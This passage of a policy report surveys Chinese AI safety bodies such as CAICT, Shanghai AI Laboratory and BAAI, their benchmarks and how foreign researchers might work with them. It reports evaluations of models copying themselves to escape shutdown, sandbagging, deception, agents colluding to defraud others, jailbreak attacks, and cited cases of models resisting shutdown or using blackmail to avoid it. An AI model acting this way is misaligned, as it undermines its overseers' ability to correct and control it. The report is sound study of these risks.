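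MIIT follows the AIIA closely, though safety is a small part of the alliance's work. A former vice minister, Wang Jiangping, chairs the AIIA's strategic committee. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* reports that he attended the February 2026 plenary with a serving MIIT official and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui. At the next plenary, in April, another MIIT official told over 300 participants that manufacturing was the "main battlefield" for AI, and the alliance announced a partnership with MIIT's AI standards committee, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*.

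Three of its working groups deal with safety governance, ethics, and policy and law. In early 2024 the law group held a seminar on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It also discussed a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars that would require safety assessments of "critical AI". The experts who guide the ethics group come almost entirely from universities with close ties to the Chinese military. Foreign researchers should know this before accepting an invitation from that group.

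### The first safety benchmark

CAICT and the AIIA's safety committee launched their AI Safety Benchmark, a standard set of test questions, in April 2024. It later became the safety part of Fangsheng, CAICT's general testing platform. The benchmark had 400,000 questions in Chinese, some with images or video. In the first round, CAICT tested eight language models on 7,343 questions in twelve categories, including personal data, gender bias, dangerous chemicals, and public order and morality. The full benchmark also covers politically sensitive content, under the heading "bottom lines and red lines".

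Each model received two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts the questions it refused to answer, so the gap between the two is its refusal rate. A model that refused every question would get 100 percent for safety and zero for responsibility. CAICT published the scores without the models' names.

One group of questions, headed "AI consciousness", covered "anti-human inclinations" and *quanli suqiu*, or "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that "rights" may be a typo for "power", which would make this a test for power-seeking. It considers "rights" more likely. Either way, the questions only test what a model writes when prompted, which is weak evidence of what it would do if it had tools and a goal.

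CAICT was considering frontier risks early on. Its June 2024 report on Fangsheng listed supporting regulators as one of the platform's four purposes, and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI might take over from humanity. That August, CAICT added attack methods to the benchmark, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

### Narrower results, then a wider framework

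The results that CAICT has published since then cover much less than the original benchmark.

| Results | Systems tested | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 8 language models | Twelve kinds of question | Scores published without names |
| 2025 | 15 models | Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | Every model above 10 percent |
| July 2025 | 15 coding models | Faulty code and help with cyberattacks | 1 controllable risk, 3 low, 9 medium, 2 high |
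| First quarter of 2026 | Agents that run on the user's device | Harmful content and unsafe tasks | Little harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks |

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, noticed that the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination. In an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he described the benchmark's scope as shrinking. He later wrote in another issue, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, that he had missed the tests of coding models. Even with those tests, the results published in 2025 left out most of the 2024 topics, as Concordia AI also observed.

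CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. The earlier framework covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new one adds frontier safety (including self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields), safety in particular industries, such as energy and finance, and the safety of agents and the platforms they run on. A month earlier, CAICT wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, that the benchmark had over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods.

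The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 are much less ambitious. It invited Chinese companies to register, planned the testing for June and July, and promised certificates and published results. Ding lists five categories and picks out an example from each:

- the safety of coding models
- the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- the security of AI smartphones
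- the use of agents to automate security work
- the share of coding that AI does by itself

None of these examples tests for deception, loss of control or help with weapons. Concordia AI concluded that the announced categories covered only part of version 2.0 and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. So far, version 2.0 is better evidence of what CAICT thinks it should test than of its ability to do so.

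### Where loss of control ranks

On 24 November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety. Concordia AI covered the report in issue 24 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China, and called CAICT "a major state-affiliated think tank".

The report ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them. Severe and likely risks from current systems get high priority. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots get medium priority, because they are common but do limited harm. Loss of control over AGI gets "medium-low" priority, because CAICT thinks it is unlikely in the near term and considers the technology immature, although it rates the potential harm as very high. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

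This ranking is reasonable for a regulator with limited staff and many current problems. But it counts technological maturity separately from likelihood, which partly counts the same thing twice, since an immature technology is also unlikely to do harm soon. The method will therefore tend to rank any new danger low until it is close, when there may be little time left to prepare. The likelihood estimate may also be out of date. By September 2026, TC260's third framework was citing cases of models that had broken out of test environments and attacked real systems. It is unclear whether CAICT has revised its ranking since.

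The November report divides frontier risks into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. It illustrates self-awareness with a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, which is a poor example because two programs can switch to a more efficient code without being aware of anything. The report also doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because Yu Xiaohui had stressed those risks in public.

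CAICT's governance report of January 2026 has better evidence. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. It also cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid a shutdown in up to 84 percent of cases. Near its end, the report calls it very uncertain whether AI that surpasses human intelligence would act in line with basic human interests. CAICT's analysts thus take loss of control seriously, but treat it as a future problem.

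### The tests of coding models

CAICT takes cyberattacks more seriously as a near-term danger, and it has measured them in more detail. Its July 2025 tests covered 15 open-source models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT's researchers turned pieces of code from real open-source projects into malicious requests, producing more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages, with 13 methods of attack.

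The worst results came when the models turned a written request into code. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attack prompts. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7 percent of the time. These rates show that the safeguards were weak, but not how much a model adds to what a novice could already download.

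The November report also covers reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive content in 6 percent of its reasoning, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to induce it. According to ChinAI, CAICT anonymised most of the report's results. Foreign researchers can therefore learn about the general state of Chinese safeguards from CAICT, but usually not which models need attention.

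### Influence on companies and influence on rules

Chinese law doesn't require companies to take CAICT's benchmark. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites several experts who said companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because they can show customers a good score. In 2026 companies could also get a certificate. These incentives give CAICT influence over industry without legal power, but they probably also limit what it tests. Buyers care whether a model invents facts or writes insecure code. A company would gain little from a certificate on deception, and a bad result could be embarrassing. This may help explain why the published results have been narrower than the framework, though CAICT hasn't given it as the reason.

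CAICT does research with some of the companies whose models it tests. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of short factual questions about safety, written by researchers from Alibaba, CAICT and Nanjing University. Alibaba also made most of the coding models CAICT tested that year. Working with developers gives testers expertise they would otherwise lack, and there is no sign that it changed any result, but it makes anonymous scores harder to trust. Testing open-source models partly addresses this, because CAICT can download them without waiting for the developer to register.

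CAICT also influences companies by documenting good practice. It drafted voluntary safety commitments that 22 companies had signed by January 2026, and it leads work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems. When the agent program OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the AIIA collected good practices from cloud providers and tested their security. CAICT researchers and colleagues from two universities found and patched a flaw in OpenClaw.

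There is less evidence that CAICT influences binding rules. The best example is the AIIA's 2019 committee on online content, whose draft requirements preceded the rules on recommendation algorithms. CAICT's position has become stronger since then. It runs the secretariat of MIIT's AI standards committee, and its researcher Wei Kai is a vice-chair of WG9. A test that works in CAICT's benchmark could therefore plausibly become part of a TC260 standard, and then part of the tests that chatbots must pass before release.

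No frontier test is known to have taken that route. Mandatory testing depends on the CAC, which relies on TC260's documents and doesn't have to use a benchmark from another ministry's think tank. CAICT's influence could also work against frontier safety. If Wei and his colleagues bring the "medium-low" ranking to WG9, they may be content to postpone tests for loss of control. WG9's priorities for 2026 are consistent with that but may equally reflect what the CAC wants.

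### What foreigners can do there

It is unclear whether any foreign company or institute belongs to the AIIA. CSET's annotated list of its 2021 members is public on GitHub. The alliance does make agreements with foreign bodies. In June 2025 it signed a memorandum with GSMA, the international association of mobile operators, to promote AI in telecommunications. A month later, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) announced an "International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) Global-Link" among other ventures. It is uncertain whether Global-Link is connected to CAICT's alliance, and both it and the GSMA memorandum are about industry rather than safety.

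CAICT's first round of tests in 2024 included a foreign model, Llama 2, made by the American company Meta, alongside seven Chinese models. Meta had released Llama 2's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so CAICT could run it without Meta's help. Its inclusion therefore isn't evidence that a foreign developer could register for a test, and the 2026 invitation was addressed to Chinese companies.

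CAICT has been more open to foreign methods than to foreign organisations. According to the November report, Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones mostly check whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. The governance report's examples of tests for deception all come from abroad. It describes experiments by Anthropic and Redwood Research that confuse a model about whether it is in training or in use, disguised tests proposed by Apollo Research, and work by OpenAI and LASR Labs on monitoring a model's written reasoning.

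Publishing a clear test with its code and results may be the easiest way for a foreign researcher to reach CAICT. Its analysts were citing Palisade's shutdown experiment within months. But CAICT may cite a test in a report without adding it to the benchmark, and there is no sign yet that it has used any of these deception tests on a Chinese model.

The best-documented joint project on frontier safety dates from March 2024. Through the AIIA's safety committee, CAICT and Concordia AI called for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. The call covered nine subjects:

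- testing models and attacking them to find weaknesses
- research on the risks of AI
- security controls, including protection of model weights
- ways to report vulnerabilities
- watermarks for AI-made content
- reporting and sharing information about risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- control and auditing of training data
- "responsible extension plans", apparently meaning policies like Anthropic's, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities

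These nine subjects closely match those in a paper on frontier safety that the British government published in late October 2023, just before its AI summit. The call therefore brought a foreign list of good practices to Chinese developers under CAICT's name, within five months of the list's publication. It is unclear how many companies replied. Concordia AI also has staff in Beijing who work in Chinese, so a group based entirely in Oxford or Berkeley shouldn't expect the same reception.

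Individual CAICT researchers also take part in international work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on priorities for AI safety research, lists Liu Bo of CAICT as a contributor, along with researchers from Palisade and from two Western AI safety and governance groups, FAR.AI and GovAI. The contributors may not have worked together closely, but a foreign researcher could write to Liu about the document.

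CAICT has also said it wants this kind of contact. In its November 2023 paper on governing large models, it recommended bringing together experts from different countries to "jointly explore testing and evaluation methods", while respecting each side's cultural diversity and "political security". CAICT is unlikely to give up its tests of political content, so a foreign partner would have to decide whether to work alongside those tests or keep to a separate project.

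A small comparison of test methods would suit both sides. The governance report says testers haven't agreed on methods, data or measures, so nobody can compare one institution's results with another's. A foreign laboratory could propose that it and CAICT run the same deception test on the same open-source models, one in English and the other in Chinese, and publish both sets of results. Neither side would need access to a company's private model. CAICT would get a tested method for a part of version 2.0 for which it hasn't yet published results, and the foreign laboratory would find out whether its test still works in Chinese.

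## What access do Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI offer?

Shanghai AI Laboratory gives foreign researchers a chance to work on tests for frontier risks with people who also write Chinese standards. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) mostly offers a chance to speak at its annual conference, whose safety forum has attracted well-known foreign speakers. Both institutes build AI models with government money and study the risks of such models. The Shanghai laboratory now seems to have the stronger links to policy, largely because its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs WG9. At either institute, it is far easier for foreigners to publish with Chinese scientists than to get a rule changed.

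### Who funds and leads them

The Shanghai municipal government funds Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the national government may too, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Since its launch in 2020, the laboratory has mainly worked to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, and it develops the Intern family of models. Zhou, who spent many years at IBM, took over after the death in late 2023 of Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer vision company SenseTime. The US government has sanctioned SenseTime over surveillance in Xinjiang, and the company shares some staff with the laboratory. A foreign university should therefore check what other posts a prospective co-author holds.

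The Beijing municipal government and the science ministry fund BAAI. Wang Zhongyuan, formerly of the video company Kuaishou, became its president in 2024, and his predecessor Huang Tiejun became chairman. Huang was early to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2021 he co-wrote one of the most detailed papers in Chinese arguing that very capable systems might escape human control. The paper uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system does what people want only until they can no longer switch it off. It repeatedly ties the danger to machine consciousness, which some prominent Western researchers consider unnecessary for loss of control.

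### Safety research in Shanghai

Until 2025 the laboratory's safety work consisted mostly of test sets. Its testing platform, OpenCompass, ranks Chinese and foreign models mainly by ability. It also includes safety tests from other groups, such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The laboratory's own SALAD-Bench tests whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons or produce toxic content. Its FLAMES test measures whether models' answers in Chinese follow certain values, including legality, data protection and traditional virtues such as harmony and courtesy.

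Zhou argued in July 2024 that safety research had fallen behind and should advance as fast as AI's abilities. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal on a graph of the two. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that his graph resembles one from METR, an American group that tests AI models. METR drew its graph in 2023 to explain responsible scaling policies, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities. The laboratory's next project had much in common with those policies, though Zhou may not have taken the idea from METR.

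### The framework written with Concordia AI

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. For each risk, a developer works out where the model will operate, who or what might cause the harm, and what capabilities the model would need. The developer then sets a red line at an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line at a scenario that could lead to it.

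A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring after release. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should not take it any further until they have reduced the risk, which may mean suspending development as well as release.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Zhou, Lu, Shao et al., 2025) applied this method to 18 models and found that none crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

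| Risk area | What the tests examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles and complete attacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pretending to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | All green |
| Self-replication | Setting up copies without human supervision | Most green, some yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
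| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Fixing laboratory protocols, dangerous knowledge, refusals | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud | No zone assigned |

Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. Many models contained considerable knowledge that could help with weapons and had weak safeguards against sharing it. But Zhou and colleagues wanted a more detailed study of the threat before placing those models firmly in the yellow zone. They also found that newer models had lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. They describe their thresholds as preliminary, and no Chinese law requires a developer to act on them.

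### How much the results show

The self-replication test put each model in charge of a service on a small computer cluster and then overloaded the service. Nobody told the model to copy itself, but it had the commands to do so. Among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the smallest never succeeded, the middle one succeeded in 40 percent of runs, and the largest succeeded in every run. The largest also made too many copies every time, whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed the task without ever making too many. Zhou and colleagues proposed a safety score of 0.4 as the yellow line, and several Qwen models scored below it.

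An engineer might welcome extra copies of an overloaded service, so the test measures a model's restraint more than any tendency to escape. The summary of the results also conflicts with the chapter on this test. In the summary, only certain reasoning models reached the yellow zone, but the chapter lists Qwen-2.5-72b, which isn't a reasoning model, among those below the threshold. In the chapter, the newer Qwen 3 models also made too many copies less often when they reasoned before acting.

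In the collusion test, ten malicious AI agents tried to defraud a hundred others on a simulated social network. DeepSeek's R1 had the highest success rate, defrauding 41 percent of its targets, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 17 percent. When the experimenters stopped the R1 agents from cooperating, their success rate also fell to 17 percent, which is good evidence that cooperation accounted for the difference. The targets were all AI agents running on a mid-sized Qwen model, and people might be harder or easier to fool.

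Zhou and colleagues named DeepSeek's R1 as the most dangerous model in this test, whereas CAICT usually hides the names of models that do badly. China's leaders were celebrating DeepSeek that year, and Xi Jinping had met its founder a few months earlier, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. State funding evidently didn't stop the laboratory from criticising a favoured company. But the laboratory assessed none of its own Intern models, and an outside partner could reasonably ask it to include them next time.

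### The 2026 update

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas. It assessed 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, but again no Intern model. It didn't repeat the collusion, biological or chemical tests. Its overview of the risk areas doesn't give zones, so readers can't easily tell whether any area has moved from green to yellow.

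The researchers added 17 difficult scenarios to the cyberattack test. The models had limited success, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the threat of advanced attacks by AI acting alone was still low. Their conclusion covers only models available by the end of January 2026. They also found that setting an attacking AI against a defending one raised the success rate of repairs to vulnerable software by more than 30 percent.

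The update also found that mixing in as little as 1 to 5 percent of flawed training examples from one field made a model less honest in unrelated fields. Removing flawed examples helped only a little. Agents that learned from their own past work picked up unsafe shortcuts, and safety reminders in the prompt did not reliably stop this.

A harder self-replication test covered only the models from 2025. An automatic process kept shutting down the model's service, and the model could keep it running only by setting up a separate copy elsewhere in the cluster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, managed this in 70 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 managed it in 40 percent, but it made too many copies in 90 percent of runs. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues had attributed the same model's perfect record to strong safety training. The new result suggests that its restraint depended on the situation.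 The prompt also told the model to keep the service available at all times, so it was partly following instructions when it made copies.

### Working with the Shanghai laboratory

Laboratory staff and three people from Concordia AI wrote the 2025 assessment. Everyone who wrote the update lists the laboratory as their employer. As with CAICT's joint project, a foreign institute can't assume it would get the same reception as Concordia AI.

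Foreigners can join ordinary research papers more easily. MM-SafetyBench, a test released in 2023 by researchers at the laboratory and elsewhere, showed that adding a related picture often makes a model more willing to answer a dangerous question. One co-author, Jindong Gu, was at the University of Oxford. Papers like this usually begin with scientists who already know each other's work, so a foreigner would do better to write to a researcher who developed a particular test than to the laboratory's management.

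There is much less evidence that the laboratory hires or hosts foreign safety researchers, though it employs Chinese scientists who have worked abroad, including Zhou. In late 2024 *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found no international safety cooperation organised by the laboratory, although its senior staff attended meetings organised by others. According to the same review, the laboratory apparently wanted more contact with foreigners. At WG9 Zhou suggested mutual recognition of test results, which he could try first at his own laboratory.

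As with CAICT, a foreigner can also influence the laboratory's work by publishing useful methods and results. The 2025 assessment used Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, to measure how well AI agents perform. The update's experiment on flawed training data follows up a February 2025 finding by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues that training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. Liu and colleagues also cite METR's measurements of how quickly AI agents are improving as a reason for doing the update.

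Both editions would have benefited from outside review. The first has the conflict over reasoning models, and the second adds 34 posts about safety to 12 about attacks, out of 100, and gets 38 percent instead of 46. Checking a draft or repeating one experiment would be a modest first project for a foreign group. It would also show whether the laboratory shares enough detail for others to reproduce its results.

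### From the laboratory to the standards

The laboratory was helping to write standards well before Zhou became chair of WG9. In July 2023 its assistant director, Qiao Yu, began leading a national group on standards for large models, whose other members included Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. The laboratory also leads a working group on safety testing under the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body that the CAC manages. The working group includes universities, technology companies and the national cybersecurity emergency team.

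One of these projects, the MM-SafetyBench paper with an Oxford co-author, may have influenced an official Chinese standard. After it came out, the laboratory helped to draft a guide to testing the safety of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Shanghai's branch of the internet regulator proposed the guide, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security was among the other drafters. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found little public information about the guide, and the shared subject doesn't prove that the drafters used the benchmark.

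It is also unclear how far the 2025 framework has spread. TC260's third framework also addresses loss of control but has five risk levels instead of three zones, so the committee did not simply adopt the laboratory's system. No published WG9 standard is known to use the yellow or red lines. Zhou's position helps most with getting a proposal onto the agenda. The CAC, the police and the companies in the working group can still object to a test they consider too costly or too remote from current problems.

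### What BAAI tests

BAAI's open-source test platform, FlagEval, mainly measures how capable a model is. Its "Safety and values" category checks whether a model helps with crimes or cyberattacks or reveals private information, but also whether it produces content "harmful to the national image" or "maliciously slanders" the Communist Party. As of October 2024, the platform had no tests of whether a model could copy itself or escape human control.

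Foreign researchers should therefore ask for the results on each group of items before comparing FlagEval with a Western benchmark. They could also offer tests for the missing frontier risks as a separate module. Such a module might get more users on OpenCompass. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, OpenCompass had more than ten times as many stars (users' bookmarks) as FlagEval in 2024, although stars are a rough measure of popularity.

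Foreign researchers can also work with BAAI on international standards. In 2024 its chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, was chairing an IEEE working group on how to evaluate large language models. IEEE, an international association of engineers, admits foreigners to its working groups, as individuals or through their employers depending on the project. A researcher could join without an invitation from BAAI and work with its staff on definitions and test methods. The finished standard would be voluntary, and safety was one of its four principles, alongside versatility, intelligence and efficiency.

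### The BAAI Conference and the work with Singapore

The BAAI Conference, held in Beijing each June, is one of China's leading AI conferences and included a forum on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Speakers at the two forums included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Chris Olah of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They and their Chinese counterparts discussed responsible scaling policies and "scalable oversight", or helping people judge the work of AI systems too complex to check unaided. BAAI also co-hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

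The 2024 conference is the best evidence that a foreign speaker there can affect a policy debate. During a panel on AI safety, comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark led several Chinese panellists to support the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues had seen no earlier sign that China might set one up. Eight months later, a group of Chinese experts launched CnAISDA. But Britain and the United States had already created their institutes, and some of the Chinese experts wanted one of their own. Tegmark probably gave them a good occasion to say so in public, and the idea might well have come up without him.

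In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it. BAAI's conference still attracted prominent foreigners that June, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, who are both based in Canada. Bengio spoke about the danger of AI agents that people can't control. Their attendance is encouraging for other foreign speakers, though US employers may be more cautious. Anyone interested in the next conference can check the online programme for a safety forum and the names of its organisers, who usually choose the speakers.

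BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The work seems to have been part of a challenge that Singapore's government ran in late 2024, where testers from nine Asian countries tried to get culturally biased answers from four language models. It is unclear how much BAAI contributed. Cultural bias is an easy subject to work on together because each country knows things the others don't and nobody has to reveal secrets. Joint tests of whether models give help with weapons would need much more trust, but an exercise on bias still lets the two sides settle practical matters such as how to record and score an attack.

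### Has BAAI lost influence?

BAAI has probably lost influence on safety policy since 2024, at least relative to the Shanghai laboratory. In October 2023 the China Cyberspace Security Association set up a committee on AI safety and governance, with Huang Tiejun of BAAI and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai laboratory as its two vice-chairs. This gave the two institutes equal rank in a body close to the CAC. But in WG9, Zhou is the chair and BAAI has no vice-chair.

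BAAI also has a newer competitor, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi. According to Singer and colleagues, it acts as a kind of AI safety institute for the municipality. In February 2026 its researchers published *ForesightSafety Bench*, a test of frontier risks (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists five affiliations, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences but not BAAI. One paper can't show that Beijing's officials now prefer Zeng's institute, but the institute gives them another source of advice on safety and gives foreign researchers another possible technical partner in the city.

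The science ministry, one of BAAI's funders, has also lost its leading role in AI rules, which may have weakened BAAI's link to the agencies that write them. But BAAI belongs to CnAISDA, and Huang still chairs the institute. BAAI's influence never depended mainly on formal posts. In 2019 it brought universities and large technology companies together to write the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuing research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. It could bring such groups together again if its conference keeps attracting the right people.

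### From co-authorship to influence

Both laboratories can be open to foreign ideas in research but cannot promise that any will reach a regulator, because a standard requires wider agreement than a joint paper. A few willing scientists can write a joint paper if their employers approve. Everyone involved gets a publication, and nobody else has to change what they do. Officials and companies with other priorities have to agree to a standard, which may impose costs on the companies.

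Joint research is more likely to reach policymakers when a co-author also helps draft standards. This is fairly common at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and foreign researchers can ask about it before choosing a partner. The topic also matters, since a tested method for measuring whether an AI agent stops on command fits WG9's 2026 priorities better than a general paper on deception.

Companies offer a shorter route than committees. In early 2026 Concordia AI and two researchers based in the United States, Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, helped to organise a workshop in Paris on managing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was published that November, written by five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes such models. It is unclear how much the workshop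 contributed to the framework. But Z.AI can apply the framework to its own models without waiting for a regulator, and if it does, WG9 would have a working example from a Chinese company to consider.

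## Which institutes at Tsinghua and Peking University advise the government?

The best-documented advisers work at Tsinghua. Xue Lan, who leads its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), advises the State Council and chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms for AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). A Peking University professor has lectured China's top leaders on AI, but there is much less evidence that the university's institutes influence AI rules. Foreigners can study at both universities, speak at their forums and write papers with their professors, but they can't expect to join the expert committees or send the internal memos through which those professors advise the state.

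### How professors advise the state

Other agencies besides the CAC also borrow experts. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, because they bring technical knowledge and know what other countries are doing. But Chinese universities are not independent of the state. Their presidents are generally party officials, and their research priorities tend to follow national ones.

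Some professors sit on expert committees attached to a ministry while keeping their university jobs. A ministry can publish a document in the name of such a committee and see how people react before it commits to a regulation.

Other institutions carry out studies for the state. The Chinese Academy of Engineering runs advisory projects, and its journal of strategic studies published the 2021 paper on the "treacherous turn" co-written by Huang Tiejun of BAAI. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a research body directly under the State Council, drafted a model AI law as part of a project on ethics review. Officials are more likely to read a study they asked for than an ordinary journal article.

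Professors also write *neican* (internal reference reports), short confidential memos that a university, think tank or state news agency passes up to officials. If a leader writes a comment on a memo, the agencies under that leader may have to act on it. Universities often count such comments as achievements in staff assessments. A foreigner's finding could reach a senior official this way, but nobody outside the system could confirm that it had.

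A few professors lecture the leadership in person at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first session on AI, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. Singer and colleagues report that the official account of the second session called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Outsiders can't tell whether Zheng suggested these systems or officials had already decided on them.

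Personal ties are the hardest channel to document. People move between universities and government. Fu went to Tsinghua after her diplomatic career, and Chen Jining went from president of Tsinghua to environment minister and later party secretary of Shanghai. A professor with former colleagues in office may be able to raise an idea before anyone starts drafting policy. A foreigner choosing a Chinese partner can at least ask which committees a professor sits on and which agencies have commissioned their work.

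### Xue Lan's committee and the 2021 norms

The science ministry's expert committee on AI governance is better documented publicly than most. Xue chaired it, and its members include Zeng Yi, who now runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The committee issued governance principles in June 2019 and the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021.

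The norms apply to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. They state that people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to stop interacting with it or shut the system down at any time, so that AI is always under human control. Singer and colleagues regard this as the first significant appearance of concern about catastrophic risks in Chinese policy. That may be a generous reading, since an ordinary app with a working off switch would satisfy much of the passage. The norms contain no guidance on how a developer should keep control of a system that resists being switched off.

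The norms also have no legal force. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists them as non-mandatory guidance. Human control has remained a theme of official texts, and TC260's third framework includes a principle on preventing loss of control. But TC260's drafters could draw on five more years of Chinese and foreign research, so the norms are at most one source of that principle.

Binding duties came later from a different ministry, when MIIT and nine other bodies issued the final measures on ethics review of AI on 2 April 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit". According to CSET, which translated the draft, reviewers must confirm that a technology doesn't endanger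 human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

Under these measures, foreigners who want to run a joint experiment at a Chinese university should ask early whether the project needs review and whether it counts as high-risk, which would require a further round of expert review. The university may use an outside service centre for either round, but not the same centre for both. CAICT, MIIT's think tank, plans to help write the supporting standards and is considering a review centre of its own, so it may end up with more influence over ethics in practice than Xue's committee has had.

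The committee's standing depends partly on the science ministry's, and the ministry no longer leads on AI rules. Xue's ties to the State Council therefore probably matter more today than his work for the ministry.

### Four leaders at Tsinghua

Tsinghua is the organisational centre of CnAISDA, whose listed address is on its campus, but the institutes there do quite different work.

| Institute | Leader | Subject | Best-documented link to policymakers | Main opening for foreigners |
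|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-AIIG | Xue Lan | AI policy and international governance | Xue's advice to the State Council and science ministry | International forum and expert dialogues |
| CISS | Fu Ying | International security, including military AI | Fu's career in the Foreign Ministry | Expert dialogues |
| Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, and College of AI | Andrew Yao | Computer science and AI research | A letter of praise from Xi Jinping | Technical papers and scientists' dialogues |
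| Institute for AI Industry Research | Zhang Ya-Qin | AI for industry, such as transport and health care | Zhang's membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Technical papers |

Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and taught at George Washington University before returning to China in the 1990s. He has published on extreme AI risks with foreign scientists, and in 2024 he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good. I-AIIG studies how other countries govern AI and makes recommendations for China. It is hard to trace a particular rule to one of these recommendations, so most of the evidence for I-AIIG's influence concerns Xue's personal influence.

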